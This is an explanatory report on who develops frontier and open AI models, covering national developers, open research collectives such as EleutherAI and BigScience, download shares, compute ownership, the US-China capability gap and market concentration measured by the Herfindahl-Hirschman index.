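France's leading developer is Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023 after working at the French laboratories of DeepMind and Meta. Mistral releases many of its models with open weights and presents itself to European companies and governments as an alternative to American suppliers. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder. Mistral is therefore more European than purely French, although its founders and head office are in France.

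Cohere is a Canadian developer that Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded in Toronto in 2019. As an intern at Google, Gomez had helped write the paper that introduced the transformer. Cohere sells its Command models mainly to businesses, especially those that want to keep their data on their own machines. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

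Data for 2026 are still incomplete and may not show every other country with a notable model, but several have developers that could qualify. In the United Arab Emirates, state-funded institutes in Abu Dhabi train the Falcon and K2 models. In India, Sarvam AI trains models for Indian languages with government support. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, training data and code.

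### Three ways of taking part

Britain takes part in frontier AI development through Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. British taxpayers do not have to pay for the laboratory's computers, but Alphabet can replace its leaders or move its projects without British consent. Alphabet would struggle to replace the London researchers quickly, so they probably have more influence over Google's plans than the British government does.

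South Korea's support for domestic companies costs the public much more but gives the government some control over how they develop models. The ministry required teams to train their own models and eliminated even a company as important as Naver for breaking that rule. If a foreign supplier withdrew, South Koreans could keep running the resulting models on machines they already had. But they would still depend on Nvidia for new chips, and a domestic model offers limited protection if most workplaces have built their systems around a Chinese one.

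Israel contributes mainly through people who work for foreign firms. Their work brings in salaries, taxes and the proceeds of company sales, and needs little public money. Israeli engineers also work on equipment that would be hard for a new competitor to copy, but their employers own the designs and decide who may buy the products.

A country can move from one of these positions to another. DeepMind in Britain was independent until 2014, and Decart in Israel was independent until November 2026. A country can also move the other way. Mistral's founders learned much of their trade at American-owned laboratories in Paris before starting their own company. This requires experienced people with enough money to start a developer at home and keep it independent. AI21 did not raise enough to keep up with the leaders, and a $7.5 billion price gave Decart's owners a reason to sell.

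## Where do open research collectives fit?

Open research collectives have had influence mainly through datasets, software and fully documented models, which companies also use. They have not trained the most capable models of their time, and the leading companies have pulled much further ahead of them in compute since 2022. The two best-known collectives are EleutherAI, which began as an online chat group and is now a small institute, and BigScience, which brought hundreds of researchers together for about a year and a half to build one language model.

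### EleutherAI's volunteer years

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on the chat service Discord. OpenAI had just presented GPT-3 but kept its weights private, and the group wanted to build a similar model that anyone could download. Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

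Anyone could join the server, read almost all of the discussion and offer to help. A member with an idea usually tried it alone first, then recruited others and asked for a share of the group's computing power. Phang and colleagues say that some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks. The drawbacks were that volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and that a better-funded laboratory could take an idea from the chat and publish it first.

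The group's first major release was the Pile, a collection of about 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. Members assembled it because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, and they published it around New Year's Day 2021.

EleutherAI worked independently of the large companies but trained its models on borrowed computers. Leahy already had free access to Google's TPU chips through a programme for researchers. In January 2021 CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company, offered Nvidia chips as well. According to EleutherAI (2021), neither side paid the other. In return for the chips, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the model's weights and try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying code, and CoreWeave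 also liked the idea of breaking that monopoly.

A worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's hardware. In the meantime, EleutherAI used Google's chips to train GPT-Neo, released in March 2021 with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, released in June with 6 billion. The group later trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 of CoreWeave's Nvidia A100 chips and released it in February 2022 under a licence that allows almost any use. The model had 20 billion parameters, making it the largest of its type with public weights but about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which EleutherAI had originally hoped to match.

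In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) defend publishing the model's weights. They argue that keeping weights private does too little to prevent misuse and mainly stops outside researchers from studying large models, including for safety. This argument was stronger in 2022, when researchers had few large models to download, than it is now.

### From chat server to institute

EleutherAI's reliance on volunteers did not work well for long. By early 2023 Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company, and other members had taken jobs or started organisations of their own. The group concluded that most people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour-a-week job. It became a non-profit institute funded by donations and grants, and more than twenty regular contributors began working on research full-time.

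The institute also shifted towards studying how large models work, since other organisations were now releasing them. Its main product that year was Pythia, a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, which it trained on computers supplied by the British company Stability AI. It trained eight of the models on the Pile and the other eight on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Within each group, it trained every model on the same text in the same order. It saved each model at 154 points during training and published every copy.

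With a model's training data and saved versions from partway through training, researchers can run experiments that finished weights alone do not allow. For example, Biderman and colleagues went back to a late stage of training, changed most masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and retrained the model from there. The new version showed less gender bias on their chosen test. They also found that a passage's position in training made no difference to how likely the model was to memorise it.

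EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, so it is smaller than when it became an institute. In 2025 it and several partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. This addressed a legal weakness of the original Pile, which included many thousands of pirated books. The partners also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, to show that the data was good enough to use.

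Much of EleutherAI's current work concerns the safety of open-weight models. A user who has downloaded a model can often remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data, so that fine-tuning could recover less knowledge of such weapons. The resulting models withstood much more fine-tuning than models with ordinary safeguards. EleutherAI also runs a programme with the safety organisation FAR.AI to support more research of this kind, and a yearly scheme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers.

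### BigScience and its 30 working groups

BigScience was a temporary project from the start. It grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and managers at two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI buys the country's research supercomputers, and IDRIS operates one called Jean Zay. They agreed to use Jean Zay to train a language model about the size of GPT-3 that academics could study. French laboratories and companies joined as founding members before the project opened to the rest of the world.

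More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project, but many did little or nothing. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) identifies 365 who contributed to the published results. The 308 whose location was known lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Summaries of the project, such as GENCI's (2022), often give the 38 countries alongside the full 1,200, although the country count covers only those 308 people.

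The participants divided the work among ten groups at first and 30 by the end. Some groups chose the model's design or kept its training running, while others collected text, wrote tests, studied the law or drafted an ethical charter. The data groups assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 30% of the text was in English, but only 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel, was in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia.

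Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing collection of web text. They wanted broad participation so that people outside a few rich companies would have a say in how such a model was made. Involving so many people slowed the work, because the groups depended on one another's results and had to agree on decisions, while they had the supercomputer only for a limited time.

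BigScience never became a legal entity. This made it easier for employees of other companies to join without asking for formal approval, but it also meant the project could not pay contributors or cover costs such as data licences, and left it unclear who would be legally responsible for the model. When volunteers could not reach a decision in time, Hugging Face often supplied the staff or resources to solve the problem. Two of its employees also managed the project, one full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

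### BLOOM, its licence and its successors

The BigScience Workshop released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022, about six weeks after the project's closing workshop. Its paper *BLOOM* (2024) reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, with 32 more in reserve.

BLOOM did fairly well in English for a model trained on so many languages. Biderman and colleagues found it weaker than comparable models on three English tests but not on five others.

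BLOOM's licence is less permissive than GPT-NeoX-20B's. Anyone can use the model for free, but the licence forbids 13 kinds of use, such as giving medical advice, and the same limits apply to models derived from it. BLOOM is therefore not open source under the usual definition, which requires permission to use a work for any purpose. BigScience released its code separately, without these limits.

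BigScience had several successors. BigLAM collected data from libraries, archives and museums, and the European Commission funded a group working on models for speech and text. The most productive was BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the American software company ServiceNow. It released StarCoder, a model for writing computer programs, in 2023. The following year, it relied on the chipmaker Nvidia, rather than a public supercomputer, to train the largest version of StarCoder2.

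BLOOM is hard to assign to a country. The French state supplied the computers, the largest group of contributors lived in the United States, and the company that convened the project is legally American but has strong French ties.

### Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI

Hugging Face is a private company with its head office in New York and a large office in Paris. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded it in 2016. Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. It is American by legal seat, although French officials have often treated it as a partner. The president of CNRS, the French national research organisation, called BigScience an "original public-private partnership" in a statement published by GENCI.

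Hugging Face earns money by selling computing power and extra services to users of its platform. It also trains some models itself, mostly small ones such as the SmolLM series, so it is a developer too. But describing BLOOM simply as Hugging Face's model would leave out the hundreds of people who built it and the government that paid for the computing.

The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established in 2014. It often collaborates with universities, but it is not a collective, because it employs its own researchers and decides what they work on. Like Pythia, its OLMo models come with their weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, but they are much larger. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a combined $152 million for an open-model project led by the institute.

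EleutherAI now falls between these types. It has paid staff and a legal identity, like the Allen Institute, but outsiders can still follow and join much of its work on Discord.

### Who publishes the models that people download?

Collectives and volunteers look much more important in download figures than in counts of notable models. The fullest source for download figures is the study by Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face.

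They kept the 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site, that had at least 200 downloads. These models account for 97.6% of all downloads. To limit the effect of automated systems, they counted no more than one download per user per day. For most results, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because some widely used software automatically fetches old models for testing, which can make a model that hardly anyone uses look popular.

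Hired annotators recorded further details by hand, such as whether the training data was public, for the 200 most downloaded models each week. This smaller sample contains 2,875 models, which account for about half of all downloads.

| Publisher's country or type | All models, June 2020–August 2025 | Models created August 2024–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
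| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

China has a small lead over the United States among the newer models. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together make up more than four-fifths of the Chinese share. Stability AI probably accounts for almost all of the British share, since its Stable Diffusion account alone had 3.6% of all downloads.

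More than half of the downloads of newer models are not assigned to any country. The table appears to credit whoever published each file, and many publishers only adapt other developers' models, so this does not mean that volunteers trained most of the models people use. The lmstudio-community account alone makes up more than two-thirds of the share for international and online groups, so groups like EleutherAI and BigScience can account for only a small part of this category. The account converts models for LM Studio, a program made by an American start-up, so its "international" label is debatable.

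Germany has only 0.4% in the table, but it is one of the most prominent countries of recent years in the charts where Longpre and colleagues credit the original developer instead. The likely reason is that many people download other people's adaptations of FLUX, a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while a hobbyist may download ten and never open them again. The figures also leave out closed models and downloads from other sites. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and many people there use a domestic alternative, so the study probably understates their use of open models.

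### Groups that repackage models

Repackagers have become more important because models have grown. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are therefore still of small models, but a growing number of people want to run very large ones.

Developers typically publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any home computer has. Quantising it to four bits per parameter usually reduces quality slightly, but the model then needs only about 35 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive desktop machine. Quantised models' share of downloads rose from almost zero before 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

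Three of the largest repackagers each serve users of particular software or hardware. The lmstudio-community account prepares language models for desktop computers, comfy prepares image and video models for the program ComfyUI, and mlx-community converts models to run well on Apple's chips. Together they accounted for nearly a quarter of downloads of newer models.

Longpre and colleagues compare these groups to cloud providers because the groups make a developer's release easy to use. They have some influence over which models succeed, since many users will choose a version that works immediately, but they depend on developers for new models. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, repackagers could keep distributing the old versions but could not train a replacement.

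### Can a collective still train near the frontier?

In 2022 a collective could come fairly close to companies in training compute. The table gives estimates of training compute based on parameters and tokens, the method Epoch AI uses for Llama 2. It includes two company models from that period and two recent models from public or non-profit institutions.

| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
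|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 473 billion | 5.7 × 10²² |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| BLOOM | 2022 | BigScience | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | EleutherAI | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
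| Comma (longer run) | 2025 | EleutherAI and partners | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

BLOOM took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3 and about a sixth as much as PaLM, one of the largest models of its year. As of March 2026, the most compute-intensive model in Epoch AI's database had taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 1,300 times as much as BLOOM and about 6,000 times as much as Comma. The part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM would need roughly 375 years to do that much computation.

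Even these figures understate what a collective would need, because developers also use a lot of compute on experiments. According to *BLOOM*, the final BLOOM training run caused about 37% of the project's estimated carbon emissions, and earlier training runs, tests and other work caused the rest.

Donated spare computing capacity is unlikely to close a gap this large. CoreWeave was a small company looking for publicity when it lent EleutherAI 96 chips, but customers such as Meta and OpenAI now pay it for enormous numbers of them. Pooling volunteers' computers over the internet is difficult too, because chips training the same model have to exchange a lot of data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries, but the training used only about as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B.

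A government could provide much more compute. Training Apertus on a Swiss public supercomputer took about 16 times as much compute as training BLOOM, but about an eightieth of the largest recorded amount. A collective with access to several national supercomputers might narrow the gap further, but it would also need engineers who could work on the project for years. BigScience's volunteers had other jobs, and EleutherAI became an institute because most of its contributors could not keep up such long-term work.

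Better training methods and data help collectives get more from their compute, and a small model today can outperform BLOOM on many tasks. But companies benefit from the same improvements. A collective can also start from a strong open-weight model and train it further, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Its members can then work with nearly the best models available, but only as long as companies keep releasing them.

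### What collectives contribute instead

Collectives have been most useful when they make things that many developers need but few companies want to publish. The Pile is a good example. Biderman and colleagues list Meta's OPT, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Beijing Academy of AI's Wu Dao among the models that used it. AI21's Jurassic-1 also used it, although AI21 had not said so clearly. EleutherAI discovered this by getting the model to reproduce text from its training data, and AI21's researchers then confirmed it privately.

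EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a program for running the same tests on different models, is also widely used. Without a shared tool, two developers can get different scores on the same benchmark because they word the questions differently. BigScience adapted the harness to test more languages.

Fully open models are becoming more valuable to researchers as companies disclose less. Models whose training data was public accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only about 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. A researcher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or was trained on it needs to search the training data. Researchers can do this with Pythia and OLMo, but not with most of the stronger models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. However, the fully open models are smaller, and some behaviour appears only in larger or more capable ones, so findings from Pythia may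 not hold for the models that companies are selling now.

Collectives have also trained people. Phang was a doctoral student when he joined EleutherAI, and other early contributors were undergraduates or web developers. Several later founded organisations or found work in AI through people they had met there. Akiki and colleagues describe collaborations between lawyers, linguists and engineers who would probably not have met without BigScience. Only 24 participants answered its closing survey, but almost 70% of them said they would join a follow-up project. Most of the changes they suggested were practical, such as clearer direction, more money and the chance to join earlier.

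## How concentrated is frontier development, and why?

Frontier development is heavily concentrated in two countries. How concentrated it is among companies depends on the measure. Dozens of organisations train large models, but three American companies have nearly all the most capable ones, and two of those companies earn most of the revenue of AI start-ups.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of every participant's squared share, multiplied by 10,000:

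HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce that score. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu's sample of large models for 2025 has 164 entries, of which 79 (48.2%) are Chinese and 68 (41.5%) are American. Squaring these shares gives 0.232 and 0.172, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,040 on a 10,000-point scale. That is roughly the score for two and a half countries with equal shares. The other 17 models would raise the HHI only to 4,046 if each came from a different country, or to 4,147 if they all came from one.

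The HHI does not depend on which country is ahead. Stanford HAI's corrected count of notable models for 2025 puts the United States first, by 59 to 35, but gives almost the same score, about 4,170.

### Many developers in two countries

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of around 490 by developer for 2025, equivalent to about 20 organisations with equal shares. By country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, so the equivalent number of countries with equal shares falls from about 3.4 to 1.8.

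Both results can hold at once. Suppose 20 developers, ten American and ten Chinese, train five models each. Each developer has 5% of the models, so the HHI by developer is 500. Each country has half, so the HHI by country is 5,000. Competition among developers can therefore be strong even when few countries take part.

The 2026 figure of 5,539 is based on only 23 models. If each model counts for one country, the only split that gives this figure is 16 models for the leader, six for the second country and one for a third. Moving a single model from the leader to the second country would lower the score to about 5,200, so late additions could easily change it. The rise from 2,977 in 2023 to a little over 4,000 in 2025 is better evidence that concentration by country has increased.

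The developer score probably understates concentration at the frontier, because it gives a modest model the same weight as the best one. The HHI by developer is roughly 880 for Stanford HAI's notable models, which have to meet a higher standard. That equals the concentration of about 11 equal-sized organisations and is still well below 1,800.

### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of five million Nvidia H100s, mostly in its own TPU chips. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed by that of the H100, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s.

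Estimates of China's share vary because they count different things. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Its newest figures, from October 2026, use customs records and China's own chip production, and count chips in the country where they end up. By that count, about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States.

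ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud. It puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or 14% of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. This is the most relevant estimate for judging what Chinese developers could train, though very uncertain. Google owns slightly more than even the top of the range.

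### Who uses it

Ownership is a poor measure of the computing power developers can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
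|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. Epoch AI has not yet made similar estimates for Chinese developers, but it believes these five had the most computing power in the world.

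Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million were in operation, after allowing three months to install new chips, so the five used a little under 40%. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, hosting open-weight models, and other kinds of AI.

The leaders' share of computing power is likely to grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In May, Epoch AI gave a simple example in which the two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. They could not keep growing at that rate for much longer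 unless chipmakers greatly increased production.

Some of this growth comes from renting a competitor's machines. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI is renting out this capacity even though it has the least computing power of the five developers.

### How far ahead are the best American models?

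Researchers measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models in months or as a percentage. The gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the level of the best current Chinese one. According to Epoch AI, it averaged seven months from 2023 and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led Epoch's capabilities index in that period was American.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Both have a stake in the result. DeepSeek is selling the model, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The article also notes that independent measurements showed a steady gap, while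 CAISI found a widening one.

Percentage gaps were much smaller for most of 2026:

- The AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state-owned newspaper, gave about 3% in early October.

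These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 95, they look almost equal, even if harder questions would separate them clearly.

When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on the Artificial Analysis index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

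In late October, Artificial Analysis added tests of real software engineering and scientific research, harder reasoning problems and more unpublished questions to its index. In a December 2026 article, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth place to twelfth as a result. It has 47 points on the new version, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 65. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they give more weight to working alone on difficult tasks than to answering factual questions.

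The American lead in late 2026 is probably between six and nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine as the upper end. Very few companies hold this lead, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for nearly all of the top ten models. A company can have several models on the list, so Moonshot could rank as high as fourth among developers even though its best model is twelfth.

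### Usage and revenue

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Unlike most AI companies, it publishes usage figures. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 1,149 from its data for 20 July 2026, when the most-used provider had 19% of activity. Chinese companies' models had about 66% of activity and American companies' models had 33%.

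Other estimates of the Chinese share on OpenRouter are lower. Bloomberg reported a rise from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives 56% or 61%, depending on how it assigns models to countries. All these figures show Chinese models gaining quickly among OpenRouter's customers.

Those customers are not typical. The data don't include people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao through the developers' own apps, and Wing VC points out that these people generate far more traffic than OpenRouter does. Large businesses often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company. OpenRouter is most useful to programmers who want to compare models and switch between them, so its data probably overstate the use of cheap models, many of which are Chinese.

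Revenue is far more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Even an equal split between the two would give this group an HHI of at least 3,960. That overstates concentration in the whole industry, because the group leaves out Google and other large technology companies. The Chinese start-ups earn far less. Evli puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August, compared with on the order of $1 billion for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

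A developer can have many users without earning much from them. This affects later concentration, because revenue helps pay for the next model.

### Why few organisations reach the frontier

The cost of staying at the frontier rises every year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Better chips and longer training runs account for only part of this, so hardware spending has to roughly triple. In 2025 companies were building clusters that cost around $10 billion. If the trend continued, the largest cluster would cost $200 billion in 2030.

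Computing takes up more than half of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. At the time of the analysis, each company spent two to three times what it earned. Companies in this position need investors who will accept years of losses, and such investors are easier to find in the United States. The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI. The Chinese figure leaves out state funds, but these can't easily account for a 23-fold difference. The gap in capability between the two countries is small despite this difference in investment.

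Even a well-funded developer may be unable to get enough chips. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress, largely because of American export controls. Supply is also tight outside China. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic signed contracts for more capacity. Large customers can reserve chips years ahead, which leaves fewer for newcomers.

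Experienced staff are also scarce. Very few people have trained a model on tens of thousands of chips, and much of what they know about avoiding failed runs is unpublished. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers very large pay packages.

In a 2025 study, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that these costs give the market for general-purpose models a built-in tendency to concentrate. They point to economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent. Akimitsu describes the study as the most rigorous economic work on the question.

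Economies of scale arise because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per user if ten million people use it, but $1 per user if a billion do. A company with more users can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write software, translate documents and answer medical questions. A company that sells all three services can divide the training cost among them, whereas three specialised companies would each pay for their own model.

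This advantage has limits. Every answer uses computing power, so costs rise with the number of users. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. A model can also become outdated within months, which gives its developer little time to recover the cost of training. These limits help explain why several companies still compete at the frontier.

AI itself may be creating another advantage of scale. American companies now use their best models to speed up work on the next ones, and CFR thinks this could be widening the gap with China. Qi thinks it could matter more than chips. If so, the company with the best model will find it easier to stay ahead, especially if it uses the model internally before selling access.

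### Single suppliers further up the chain

The companies that make AI chips and their components are much more concentrated than the developers. These are Akimitsu's figures, mostly for 2025.

| Product or service | Main suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
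| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Lithography machines print the circuits on a chip, and advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC also makes the most advanced processors. Even Google needs TSMC to make the chips it designs.

A supplier's price can have little effect on AI even when the HHI is high, because an input's price affects the cost of the finished product only in proportion to its share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip only about 0.1% more expensive. A complete loss of gallium could still stop production. China used this power in 2024, when it banned gallium exports to the United States.

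These bottlenecks limit every developer, but not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. In a general shortage, chips are likely to go to buyers with long contracts and a lot of cash, which favours the companies that already lead.

### Forces that widen the field

Estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A model that needed $100 million of compute would need between $19 million and $56 million a year later, even if chips didn't improve. This lets more organisations reach last year's frontier, but it does less to help them reach this year's, because the leaders benefit too.

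A new developer can skip much of the early work by starting from an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than working out how to produce those answers independently. But a distilled model may copy the stronger one well on common tasks and less well on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but failed the hardest cyber tasks. American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, and Qi expects that Chinese developers will therefore have to rely more on their own data and training methods.

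New entrants have broadened the Chinese field. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were training models near the top of the domestic and open-weight rankings. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did about as well on most public tests. The failure of one company would therefore not remove China from the competition.

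So far these forces have mainly increased the number of developers a few months behind the leaders, and have done less to displace Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the top places.

### How many models will pass a compute threshold?

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, released that February, was the first model known to pass that threshold. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year, then assumed compute would be spread among those models much as it had been since 2010. It counted a base model and its later refinements as one model.

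| Start of year | Main projection | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – | – |
| 2027 | About 30 | About 10 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 | 528 |

The projection is difficult to check against 2026 data. Epoch AI said in May that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models released since early 2025, so a count of confirmed models would miss many of the most important ones.

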